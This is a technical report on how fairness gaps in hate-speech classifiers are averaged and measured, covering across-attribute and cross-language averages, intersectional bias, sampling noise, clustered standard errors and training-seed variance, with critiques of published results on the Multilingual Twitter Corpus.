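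| Attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 82.1 | 80.5 | 12.5 | 6.02 |
| Gender | 89.6 | 88.5 | 21.4 | 8.45 |
| Country | 81.4 | 82.2 | 10.2 | 8.32 |
| Ethnicity | 83.1 | 82.7 | 8.56 | 4.92 |

The study does not state which language each row comes from, and the rows probably come from more than one, so the drop in the column averages from 13.2 to 6.9 is not a reliable measure of how much the toolkit reduced the gap. The gap and accuracy for gender match the Polish results that Delaney and colleagues give elsewhere. The country row cannot be Polish, because one of the two Polish country groups has no hateful tweets in the test set and therefore no true positive rate.

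The other three accuracies are close to the 84.0% that the study reports for English. If those rows are for English, the matching gender gap is probably the English one of 5.13 points. The average before the adjustment would then be 9.1 rather than 13.2.

Even if every row were English, the average after the adjustment, 6.9, would combine gaps from four different systems, because Delaney and colleagues used separate training and test sets for each attribute and adjusted the thresholds for one attribute at a time. A platform could not get all four improvements by using any one of these systems. A classifier with separate thresholds for women and men, for example, may still have a large age gap, or a larger one than before. To calculate the across-attribute average for an adjusted classifier, a researcher has to keep that classifier fixed and measure all four gaps on it. Delaney and colleagues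 recommend looking at the results for each group, because these show harms directly.

### Language models on the same corpus

*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) used the corpus to test a way of removing demographic information from language models. A language model represents each tweet internally as a long list of numbers. The method uses a matrix calculation, the "spectral" part of the name, to find and delete patterns in these numbers that correlate with the author's attribute, such as gender. It does this first for all languages together and then for smaller sets of languages.

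Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on the numbers before and after the deletion, so the language models did not give verdicts in words. They tested multilingual BERT and seven Llama and Mistral models. Like Delaney and colleagues, they measured only the gap in true positive rates. These are the results for multilingual BERT in percentage points, with the averages added:

| Language | Age | Gender | Country | Ethnicity | Average |
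|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, before | 9.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| English, after | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Spanish, before | 12.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Spanish, after | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Portuguese, before | 17.6 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Portuguese, after | 13.8 | 14.4 | 0.9 | 12.3 | 10.4 |

In English, the gaps almost vanish, and accuracy falls by at most two points. In Portuguese, the average gets worse. The age and country gaps shrink, but the ethnicity gap grows from 1.0 to 12.3 points. As with OxonFair, the researchers treated each attribute separately, so the averages after the deletion combine gaps from four versions of the system.

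The English average of 6.1 points is not comparable with the SUM-ED averages of the earlier classifiers because it leaves out false positives. The comparable figure is their average FNED, which was .032 for the logistic regression, .026 for the CNN and .022 for the RNN. Multilingual BERT's .061 is about two to three times as high. Comparing it with the SUM-ED averages of .099, .084 and .096 would make multilingual BERT look like the fairest of the four. The omission is serious because, for each of the three earlier classifiers, the average gap in false positives was more than twice the gap in false negatives.

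The study also shows why a combined score needs to handle missing attributes carefully. Shao and colleagues leave country out of their main Polish results because the groups are so unequal. Their appendix reports a Polish country gap of exactly 0.0 for all eight models, with an accuracy of 99.6%. The zero probably means that the test set had too few hateful tweets to measure a gap, not that the models are perfectly fair. The other three Polish gaps for multilingual BERT are 8.8, 11.6 and 6.2 points, which average 8.9. Including the zero would lower the average to 6.7.

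Before the deletion, the Llama and Mistral models had smaller age gaps than multilingual BERT in English (5.9 to 7.8 points, compared with 9.1) but larger ones in Polish (15.2 to 20.9 points, compared with 8.8). Their country gaps in English were also smaller. The deletion worked less reliably on them. It reduced the English age gap for five of the seven models, in one case from 6.2 points to 0.2, but increased it for the other two.

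### What to publish with the score

Since the recipe can change both the size of a score and the ranking of the classifiers, a reader needs to know the recipe. Han and colleagues propose a checklist of five things to report:

- **The data**, including the size of each part of the dataset and how many posts of each class each group has.
- **The metric** for each group, such as the true positive rate.
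- **The kind of value** that goes into the calculation, meaning a score, a gap or a ratio.
- **The formula for combining groups**, and the reason for choosing it.
- **The formula for combining classes**, and the reason for choosing it.

The checklist has no separate step for attributes. A researcher who averages gaps across attributes should therefore also list the attributes and their weights, explain what happened to any attribute with too little data, and confirm that all the gaps come from one classifier in one language.

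Most of the entries are easy to fill in for the English average of .099. The metrics are the FPR and FNR, and the values are gaps from the overall rate. The average sums the groups and classes without weights and counts the four attributes equally. Huang and colleagues' only stated reason for using equality differences is that they are a standard metric. They publish the size of each group and the overall share of hateful tweets, but not how many hateful tweets each group wrote. Delaney and colleagues later supplied those counts for their own version of the data. In the English test set, 1,074 of the 3,009 tweets by one gender were hateful, and 1,459 of the 3,999 by the other.

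## What does the average hide?

An average across attributes hides how unfairness is distributed among them. Suppose one model has a gap of .09 for each of age, gender, country and ethnicity. Another has a gap of .30 for ethnicity and .02 for each of the other three. Both average .09, but the second model treats one ethnic group far worse than the other.

With four attributes, the largest gap can be anywhere from one to four times the average, so an average of .09 could mean one gap of .36 and three of zero. With more attributes, the largest gap can be an even higher multiple of the average. A researcher who tested the uneven model only on ethnicity would report a score of .30. Adding three attributes on which the model does well would lower the score to .09, even though the model's flags would be the same.

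An average over two attributes is therefore not comparable with one over four. These are the average SUM-EDs of the convolutional neural network (CNN) that Huang and colleagues tested:

| Language | Age and gender only | All four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| English | .105 | .084 |
| Portuguese | .080 | .120 |

The CNN looks fairer in Portuguese when the score covers two attributes, but fairer in English when it covers four. The Italian results cover only age and gender, so the Italian CNN's .186 should be compared with the English score for those two attributes, .105, rather than the four-attribute score, .084.

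The average can also count one disparity twice. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts from the main country and 5% of those from elsewhere, regardless of the author's age. If 80% of younger users' harmless posts come from the main country but only 20% of older users' do, the FPRs are .17 for younger users and .08 for older ones. The classifier has a country gap of .15 and an age gap of .09, although it flags harmless posts by younger and older users from the same country at the same rate.

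### Which group is worse off

Equality differences use absolute values, so they don't show which group has the higher error rate. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of .15 for women and .05 for men, and a platform replaces it with one that has these rates reversed. FPED is .10 before and after, even though women's harmless posts are now flagged a third as often and men's three times as often.

Averaging signed gaps would not solve this, because a gap of +.10 for gender and one of −.10 for age would cancel out. The signs also depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether the researcher subtracts the men's rate from the women's or the reverse. The direction is useful only if the researcher reports it separately for each attribute.

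The direction of each gap also affects how the gaps combine. If a classifier is stricter on women and on older people, older women may bear both disadvantages. If it is stricter on women and on younger people, younger women may bear both, but the average is the same.

### Averaging over languages

Averages over languages have similar problems. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, tried to make multilingual BERT fairer on the Multilingual Twitter Corpus. Their method moves the model's internal representations of posts with the same label closer together when the posts come from different languages or from authors in different groups, so that the model relies less on the language or the author's group.

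They evaluated fairness with four measures:

- **Monolingual equality difference (MED)** is the FPED within one language. The study also reports its average over languages.
- **Multilingual equality difference (MUED)** is the FPED after pooling the test posts of all languages.
- **Multilingual equality performance difference (MEPD)** shows how far the languages' macro-F1 scores are from their mean.
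- **Strategy destructiveness (SD)** shows how much a method that targets one attribute increases the average MED for the others.

MED, MUED and SD ignore missed hate, because they use only false positives. These are the main results for age:

| Method | Average MED | English MED | MUED | SD | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on all languages | .0645 | .0583 | .0306 | – | .758 |
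| FGM | .0562 | .0885 | .0472 | .0383 | .807 |
| PGD | .1293 | .0897 | .0358 | .0255 | .800 |
| Sent-Debias | .0359 | .1128 | .0774 | .0007 | .524 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | .0536 | .0964 | .0159 | .0235 | .782 |

FGM and PGD add small disturbances to the model's representations during training to make the author's attributes harder to recognise. Sent-Debias is a debiasing method that works on whole sentences.

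Sent-Debias has the best average MED and the worst MUED. The average counts all five languages equally, so Sent-Debias's small gaps in four of them (.006 to .021) offset its English gap, which is the largest of any method's. But 78% of the corpus's tweets are in English. Weighting the languages by their number of tweets raises Sent-Debias's average to .092, the highest in the table, and lowers ordinary BERT's to .053, the lowest.

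The small gaps outside English are also misleading, because Sent-Debias's AUCs in those languages range from .35 to .50, which means it ranks hateful tweets no better than chance. Lin and colleagues call this "false fairness" and explain that the model tends to put most posts in the easier category. The mean of Sent-Debias's average MEDs over age, country and ethnicity is .031, compared with .050 for ordinary BERT, so someone who saw only those averages would choose Sent-Debias.

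MUED can hide gaps too, because it pools data across languages. If a classifier is too strict on women in English and on men in Spanish, the two gaps can cancel out. Pooling can also create a gap even when no single language has one. Suppose the FPR is .15 for everyone in English and .05 for everyone in Polish. If 80% of women's harmless posts and 40% of men's are in English, with the rest in Polish, the pooled rates are .13 for women and .09 for men.

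Something like this may have happened with ethnicity. Lin and colleagues' method has a MUED of .0443, larger than its gap in English (.0428), Spanish (.0085) or Portuguese (.0167). They report no ethnicity gaps for Italian and Polish, where nearly all the users are white. If the pooled data include those tweets, a different FPR in Italian or Polish would change the white users' rate far more than the non-white users'. Without those two languages, the average MED for ethnicity covers three languages, as does the average for country, while the averages for age and gender cover five.

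SD addresses the problem that narrowing the gap for one attribute can widen it for others, which a report on a single attribute would miss. Compared with ordinary BERT, FGM reduced the average age gap from .0645 to .0562 but increased the ethnicity gap from .0278 to .0886 and the country gap from .0562 to .1065.

The published formula for SD cannot produce the published values. It averages min(change, 0) over the other attributes, where "change" is the change in an attribute's gap. Increases therefore count as zero, and SD can never be positive. But nearly all the values in the study are positive, and the rest are zero. Replacing "min" with "max", so that SD counts increases and ignores decreases, reproduces them. For example, FGM's gaps rose by .0040 for gender, .0503 for country and .0608 for ethnicity, which average .0384, almost exactly the published .0383.

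The published macro-F1 scores imply an MEPD of .146 for Sent-Debias, not the reported .0997, so its performance is even more uneven across languages than reported. The study also lists the same values for gender as for age in two places: Sent-Debias's MUED of .0774 and all five of ordinary BERT's MEDs. At least some of these repeated values are probably copying errors. The .0774 fits age better, because Sent-Debias's English gap is twice as large for age as for gender.

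### Gaps that no single attribute shows

People belong to several groups at once, and a classifier can be unfair to a combination without being unfair on any attribute alone. Here are the false positive rates of three invented classifiers for four groups with equally many harmless posts:

| Classifier | White women | Non-white women | White men | Non-white men | Gender gap | Ethnicity gap | Largest difference |
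|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | .15 | .15 | .15 | .15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossed | .05 | .25 | .25 | .05 | 0 | 0 | .20 |
| Stacked | .15 | .25 | .05 | .15 | .10 | .10 | .20 |

The crossed classifier's across-attribute average is zero, the same as the even one's, because women, men, white people and non-white people all have an FPR of .15. But it flags non-white women's harmless posts five times as often as white women's. The stacked classifier has the same largest difference as the crossed one, but its single-attribute gaps show that there is a problem.

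With equal groups, the four rates depend on four numbers:

group's FPR = overall FPR ± ½ gender gap ± ½ ethnicity gap ± ½ interaction

The interaction is half the difference between the ethnicity gaps among women and among men. In the crossed classifier, non-white women's rate is .20 above white women's, while non-white men's is .20 below white men's. The gaps therefore differ by .40, and the interaction is .20. Comparing women with men cannot detect the interaction, because it raises the rate for half of the women and lowers the rate equally for the other half.

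Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use a more extreme example, a classifier that gives a positive result to all Black men and white women and to nobody else. They call the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, but it need not be deliberate. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, later experiments found that common debiasing methods often meet fairness requirements for single attributes but violate them for intersectional groups.

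### Measuring every combination

The simplest remedy is to treat each combination as a group and calculate FPED as usual. For the crossed classifier, the four distances from the overall rate are .10 each, so the FPED is .40. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional two-group attribute. Four such attributes produce 16 groups, and 20 produce over a million.

Kearns and colleagues instead limit the unfairness to any single group. For false positives, they require that, for every group,

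(group's harmless posts ÷ all posts) × |group's FPR − overall FPR| ≤ γ

Here γ (gamma) is the largest violation the researcher will accept. If 60% of all posts are harmless, the harmless posts from each group in the crossed example make up 15% of all posts, and the violation is .15 × .10 = .015.

An auditor can search for unfairly treated groups without checking each one by training a second model to predict, from each poster's attributes alone, which harmless posts the classifier flags. If the predictions are good enough, they identify a group with an unusual FPR. Kearns and colleagues prove that this audit is as hard as a well-known learning problem that has no fast solution in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. They also propose training the classifier through a game in which an auditor finds the worst-treated group and a learner adjusts the classifier,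 repeating until neither can do better. They tested a simple version on US community crime data with 18 protected attributes.

In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) object that Kearns and colleagues' measure gives too little weight to minorities, because it multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. In their example, a classifier gives a positive result to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. When applied to overall rates of positive results, the measure gives .175 if the minority is half of the population, .063 if it is a tenth and .007 if it is a hundredth, although the two groups' rates stay the same.

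Their alternative, differential fairness, compares every pair of intersectional groups directly:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome in one group) ÷ P(outcome in another) ≤ e^ε

The score is the smallest ε (epsilon) for which this holds for all pairs and outcomes. It is zero if all groups have the same rates. In the example above it is ln(.80 ÷ .10), or 2.08, whatever the minority's size. For comparison, US regulators treat a ratio below .8 between two groups' rates of a favourable outcome as evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio of .8 corresponds to an ε of about .22.

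A differential fairness bound on intersectional groups also applies to single attributes. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for white and non-white women, so it lies between them. The same is true for men, so the ratio between women and men cannot exceed the largest ratio between intersectional groups. A small ratio between women and men does not guarantee small ratios between intersectional groups, as the crossed classifier shows.

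Foulds and colleagues compare how often groups receive each outcome. In moderation, this means comparing flag rates, which depend on base rates. They accept that false-positive measures suit cases where the harm comes from wrong predictions. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that other researchers have extended differential fairness to false positive rates. On that version, the crossed and stacked classifiers both score ln(.25 ÷ .05), or 1.61.

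### Intersectional bias in the labels

Evidence from hate-speech data suggests such patterns may already exist in the labels. In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) examined a public collection of 99,996 tweets, which fell to 91,951 after they removed duplicates. Crowdworkers had labelled the tweets as abusive (rude or hurtful, with profanity), hateful (expressing hatred towards a person or group) or normal, among other categories.

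Tweets in language typical of African Americans were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labeled "abusive", and the author's inferred gender made little difference. For the label "hateful", the combination of inferred race and gender mattered. Tweets whose language resembled that of African American men were up to 77% more likely to be labeled "hateful", while those resembling African American women's were only slightly more likely to be than white users' tweets. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for inferred party affiliation.

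These are not error rates, because Kim and colleagues did not relabel the tweets, and some may really have been more hateful. But if the labels are biased, a classifier trained on them can learn the bias, and the resulting flags will count as correct on a test set with the same labels. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022), which examined three datasets including this one, suggests that such bias may arise when annotators mislabel dialects they do not know.

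Kim and colleagues warn against taking their findings at face value. They inferred every attribute from the wording of the tweets, and their best classifiers for gender and party were right only 69% to 73% of the time. They think the effect for African American language is too large for such errors to easily explain, but the intersectional effect could be sensitive to them.

Labelling errors tend to hide interactions more than single-attribute gaps. If the errors for gender and ethnicity are random and independent, and the groups are equal in size, the measured interaction is the true one times both attributes' multipliers. Face++'s accuracy on the Multilingual Twitter Corpus gives multipliers of .888 for gender and .768 for ethnicity, whose product is .68. The crossed classifier's interaction of .20 would then appear as .136. The errors in Kim and colleagues' study may not be random, because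 the words that determined the inferred group also influenced the annotators. Such errors could have either exaggerated or hidden the effect.

### Adding an attribute to the same sentence

A more controlled approach is to add an attribute to a sentence and see whether a model's answer changes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* with a benchmark called ComFair. They used GPT-5.2 to insert attributes into items from existing fairness tests without changing the correct answer, for example turning "the woman" into "the old woman". This produced 479,066 new items, each paired with its original.

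In the task closest to hate-speech detection, ten language models had to recognise whether a sentence was biased or stereotypical. On sentences about gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of .471. Adding "white" lowered the score by .118 to .353, and adding "Black" raised it by .170 to .641, so the average change was only +.026.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many individual answers changed. When they added "white", the F1 of Qwen3-235B fell by only .002, but 5.5% of its correct answers became wrong and 20.3% of its wrong answers became correct. A stable score can therefore hide many changed answers. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of .891 with or without either word, and none of its answers switched between right and wrong. That doesn't necessarily make its decisions good, because a model that called every sentence biased would produce the same pattern.

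The study reports that adding attributes often changes the models' ranking, though the size of the effect varies by task. On the gender items, the published scores before and after adding "Black" have a rank correlation of about .92 for recognition and .83 for selection, where models choose between candidate answers. In recognition, Llama 3.3 70B fell from eighth place to last. In selection, DeepSeek's reasoning model fell from fourth to eighth, but its F1 dropped by only .012. Nine of the ten models scored above .9 in selection, so tiny differences could reorder them.

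The researchers also checked whether any extra word would have the same effect. In a selection test with five models, adding "Black" raised F1 by .102 on average, while adding "standing" lowered it by .008. But in the main selection results, adding "Black" changed the same five models' scores by less than .02 each, so the check presumably used different items.

ComFair shows that a result for one attribute may not hold when a sentence also mentions another. It does not estimate how often this harms real people, because the combinations are artificial and the attributes describe people mentioned in the text, not the people who wrote it. Most of the models are also well out of date.

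### The problem of small groups

The main argument against intersectional measures is that the groups quickly become too small. If the hateful tweets in the Multilingual Twitter Corpus's test sets were spread evenly over all 16 combinations of the four attributes, each group would have about 290 in English but only three or four in Portuguese. An FNR based on four tweets can only be 0, .25, .50, .75 or 1.

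This is why Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the group's size. They argue that discounting small groups in some way is statistically necessary, and that no classifier could be fair to every conceivable group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of the people it misjudged. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that removing the size term also removes the mathematical guarantee that a sample's results will carry over to the population.

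Differential fairness has the opposite weakness, because one small group can determine the whole score. If a classifier happens to flag none of a group's 20 harmless posts, the group's FPR is zero, and the ratio of any other group's FPR to it is infinite.

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) proposes using statistical models to estimate the rates of small groups, instead of relying on their raw counts. Such a model can use data from larger groups, for example by estimating the FPR for non-white women partly from the rates for all women and all non-white people. But if the model allows only separate effects of gender and ethnicity, it will estimate an FPR of .15 for all four groups of the crossed classifier and miss the disparity. To detect it, the model must also include interactions between gender and ethnicity, which are the hardest effects to estimate from small samples.

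A practical compromise is to combine only two attributes at a time. Four attributes form six pairs, and each pair has four groups. If the groups were equal in size, each would have about 1,150 hateful tweets in the English test set, which is enough for a useful comparison. In the Portuguese test set, each would have only about 14.

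## How much of the score is sampling noise?

Sampling noise can account for the whole score in a small test set. A test set is a sample of the posts a classifier might face, so each group's measured error rate differs somewhat from its true rate. Even if a classifier's true error rates for women and men are equal, the measured rates will usually differ, and any gap counts as unfairness in an equality difference.

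Suppose a classifier misses half of all hateful posts by women and half of those by men, and a researcher tests it on ten hateful posts from each gender. It might miss six of the women's posts and four of the men's, or the reverse. Over many such tests, the signed gaps of +.20 and −.20 would cancel out, but absolute gaps can't because they are never negative. The measured FNRs are equal in only 18% of tests, and the average absolute gap is .18, although the true gap is zero.

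Averaging over attributes doesn't remove this bias. If an even classifier has an expected gap of .18 for each of four attributes, its expected average is also .18 instead of zero. Adding more such attributes makes the score vary less from one test set to the next but doesn't bring its expected value closer to zero.

### The size of the noise

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. For the difference between two groups' error rates, it is

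standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the groups' error rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of posts (hateful ones for the FNR, harmless ones for the FPR). If the true gap is zero, the measured differences form roughly a bell curve around zero. Their average distance from zero is then √(2/π), or about .8, standard errors:

expected absolute gap ≈ .8 × standard error

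With ten posts per group and an FNR of .50, the standard error is .22 and the expected gap is .18. Halving the noise takes four times as many posts.

The inflation shrinks as the true gap grows. If the true gap is one standard error, the expected measured gap is 1.17 standard errors, and if it is two, 2.02. Subtracting 0.8 standard errors from every score would therefore overcorrect the large gaps. Noise mostly makes fair classifiers look unfair, so their scores differ less from those of truly unfair ones.

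Sampling noise raises FPED more when there are more groups, because each group has fewer posts and FPED adds up more distances. With 1,000 harmless posts and a true FPR of .10 in every group, the expected FPED is .015 for two groups of equal size and .076 for five. Dividing by the number of groups, as nFPED does, only partly helps, since the expected value still doubles from .008 to .015.

### Portuguese: 57 hateful tweets

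Huang and colleagues published their gaps without margins of error. The estimates below are this report's own, based on the published counts and a few assumptions.

The Portuguese test set contains about 278 tweets. If 20.5% of them are hateful, as in the Portuguese corpus as a whole, that makes 57 hateful tweets, roughly 32 by one gender and 25 by the other. Suppose a classifier misses a third of the hateful tweets by each gender. The standard error of the FNR gap is then

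√[⅓ × ⅔ × (1/32 + 1/25)] = .126

and the expected gap from noise alone is .10. The four classifiers' reported FNR gaps for gender range from .018 to .099, so all four are smaller than a perfectly even classifier would average.

The classifiers could still be unfair. The 95% margin of error is about ±.25, so a classifier with a measured gap of .02 could easily have a true gap of .20.

The number of hateful tweets is itself uncertain. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) gives a higher share of hate for the dataset from which the Portuguese tweets come, and the accuracy and F1 scores that Huang and colleagues report imply a higher share still:

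| Basis for the share of hate | Share | Hateful test tweets by gender | Expected FNR gap from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus statistics | 20.5% | 32 and 25 | .10 |
| Source dataset | 31.5% | 49 and 39 | .08 |
| Reported accuracy and F1 | 39% | 61 and 47 | .07 |

With the highest share, the largest reported gap would exceed the expected noise but still be well below the .18 needed to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

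The average across attributes has the same problem. If the FPR is .20 and the other attributes divide the tweets about as evenly as gender does, a classifier with equal underlying error rates across groups would have an expected average SUM-ED of .12 to .14 in Portuguese. The CNN scored .120 and the RNN .115. In English, the same error rates would produce an expected score of only about .02, because the test set is about 45 times as large. The CNN's lower English average, .084, may therefore reflect the size of the test set more than any difference in fairness.

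Later work on the corpus has the same problem. Shao and colleagues had 163 Portuguese test tweets with ethnicity labels, 86 from one group and 77 from the other. If 39% were hateful, noise alone would produce an expected gap of about 9 percentage points in the true positive rate. The ethnicity gap grew from 1.0 to 12.3 points after they deleted demographic information, but that increase may be due to chance. They report each gap without an uncertainty interval.

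### Polish: 86 people

Only 86 people wrote the 10,919 Polish tweets, but the standard error formula assumes that the tweets are independent. Tweets by one person often share topics, slang and opponents, so a classifier that wrongly flags one of them is more likely to wrongly flag others.

The way researchers gathered the tweets encouraged such clusters. In *Expert-Annotated Dataset to Study Cyberbullying in Polish Language*, Ptaszynski, Pieciukiewicz and colleagues (2023) started from 19 prominent Twitter accounts and the replies to them, picked ten accounts at random, and downloaded those accounts' tweets and the replies they received. They shuffled the tweets to make annotators less likely to give consecutive tweets from one account the same label. But they treated each tweet as a separate item, partly because Twitter's interface did not let them reconstruct the conversations.

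A clustered standard error takes the grouping into account. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags, it is

clustered standard error = √[ordinary standard error² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)]

*s* is 1 for a flagged post and 0 for any other, and *s̄* is the average of *s*. The sum covers every pair of different posts by the same user, with each pair counted in both orders. If the classifier tends to flag either many or few of a user's posts, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

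Computing this requires the individual predictions, which Huang and colleagues did not publish, but the possible range is easy to estimate. A 15% Polish test set would have about 1,492 harmless tweets, or 17 per user. Suppose that the FPR is .10, that half of the users are women, and that everyone wrote equally many tweets. The noise then depends on how strongly the classifier's answers for one user's tweets correlate:

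| Correlation within a user | Equivalent number of independent tweets | Expected FPR gap from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,492 | .012 |
| .1 | 566 | .020 |
| .5 | 163 | .038 |
| 1 | 86 | .052 |

If the classifier gives all of a user's harmless tweets the same answer, the test set provides no more information than 86 independent tweets would. The effective number is even lower because some users wrote far more than others. Reducing the sampling noise would require tweets from new users, since more tweets from the same users would add almost no information.

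Clustering matters much less in English, where users averaged 1.3 tweets each. Portuguese is in between, with about three tweets per user, so its noise estimates are probably somewhat too low.

### Correcting the summary

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examine six "meta-metrics", their term for ways of summarising differences between groups. They prove that noise inflates three of them: the average distance from the mean, the largest distance from the mean, and the variance. The proof for the two distances uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. The same proof covers FPED when the groups are equal in size, because FPED is then the average distance multiplied by the number of groups.

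The evidence for the other three measures comes from simulation. These measures are the largest difference between two groups, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, and the generalized entropy index, a measure of economic inequality. The simulation divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and each setting was run 1,000 times. All six measures came out too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. A classifier could therefore look less fair by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

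The variance has an exact formula for the inflation:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of .80. The true variance between groups is zero, but sampling noise adds .80 × .20 ÷ 50 = .0032 to the measured variance, so the groups' measured accuracies typically differ from the mean by almost 6 percentage points. When the true accuracies instead range from .10 to .90, the true variance is .055 and noise adds only about .004.

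Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance, and set the result to zero if it is negative. With two groups, the corrected variance is positive only if the gap is larger than its standard error. If the Portuguese test set has 57 hateful tweets, the correction would reduce all four gender gaps in FNR to zero.

An estimate also needs an interval, which researchers often compute with the bootstrap. They draw many samples from the test data, each the same size as the original, with replacement, so some posts appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the score on each sample and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

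But a bootstrap sample adds new noise to rates that are already noisy. Its variance around the true rate is nearly twice the original sampling variance, so subtracting the noise once is not enough. Lum and colleagues propose a "double-corrected" estimator, which subtracts both layers. They then checked how often each type of 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations:

| Groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
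|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal size, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal size, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal size, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the ordinary intervals missed the true value every time, so a researcher using them would have found "significant" unfairness in every test of a fair model.

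They also tested a classifier that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data included five racial groups and eight age groups, and the smallest group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for differences in the true positive rate excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it. An interval that includes zero may also include a serious disparity, so the corrected intervals neither establish a disparity nor rule one out.

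### Training the same model twice

Intervals computed from the test set treat the classifier as fixed, but training also involves chance. A random seed determines the order in which the model sees its training posts and the initial values of some of its parameters, so retraining with another seed gives a slightly different classifier and a different gap.

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 language models to detect toxic text and measured how much the random seed affected each model's unfairness. They compared posts that mention a topic, such as religion, with posts that do not, and took the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. On Jigsaw's large collection of online comments, changing only the seed moved this gap by up to .05. On HateXplain, a much smaller dataset, it moved the gap for religion by .15 or more for several models, which is about as much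 as the gap varied across the 14 models.

One model, DeBERTa-large, had a gap of .11 with one seed and .30 with another. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless posts) stayed between .79 and .80, so a researcher checking only accuracy would not have noticed the difference. Some of the spread on HateXplain may be sampling noise, since two versions that are equally fair in general can still show different gaps on a small test set.

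Larger models had slightly smaller gaps, but model size explained only 13% of the variation on Jigsaw's data (correlation −.36) and 4% on HateXplain (−.19). All of these models are tiny by current standards, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's LLMs.

The order of the training data seems to be the main cause of variation in fairness between training runs. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network on US census data 50 times under each of several conditions. Changing only the data order produced about as much variation in fairness as changing every source of randomness, while changing only the initial parameters produced little. They trace the variation to under-represented groups, for whom the model's predictions change most during training.

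Newer evidence comes from speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a model with six seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the most transcription errors, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds, while the usual bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. In a test of accents, they enlarged the test set almost fourfold. The bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed, so more test data can't replace more training runs.

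More training data helped. The random seed affected fairness more than the amount of audio compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of speech, but in only 6 of 30 with 960 hours.

Ginjala and colleagues suggest interpreting a difference between two single runs only if it exceeds 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds. The factor is 1.96 × √2 because both runs vary. If a hate-speech classifier's average gap had a standard deviation of .02 between seeds, two models' average gaps would have to differ by more than .055.

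Variation across training seeds matters when a researcher claims that one architecture or debiasing method is fairer than another, but a platform choosing between two finished classifiers can ignore it because it will deploy those exact versions.

### What a comparison of two models needs

Comparing two models requires a confidence interval for the difference between their averages. Separate intervals for each model can overlap even when the difference is clear, because both models are tested on the same posts and often misclassify the same ones.

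Suppose model A wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 harmless posts and model B flags 80, with 70 posts in common. If different posts had been used for each model, the standard error of the difference in FPR would be .013, and the difference of .02 could be chance. But the models disagree on only 40 posts, of which A flags 30 and B flags 10. A paired calculation uses the difference between the models on each post:

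paired standard error = √[variance of the differences ÷ *n*]

This gives .006, and a 95% interval of about .008 to .032. The same 1,000 posts now show that A has the higher FPR.

For an across-attribute average, the bootstrap can do the pairing and handle the clusters at once:

1. **Train each model with several seeds**, unless the comparison concerns two finished models.
2. **Draw users at random, with replacement**, and take all the test posts of each user drawn. Use the same users for both models.
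3. **Calculate both averages** on these posts, taking the mean over a fresh random draw of each model's training runs, and subtract one average from the other.
4. **Repeat this a few thousand times** and report the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing whole users preserves the clusters. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples clusters this way. The precaution can matter a great deal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

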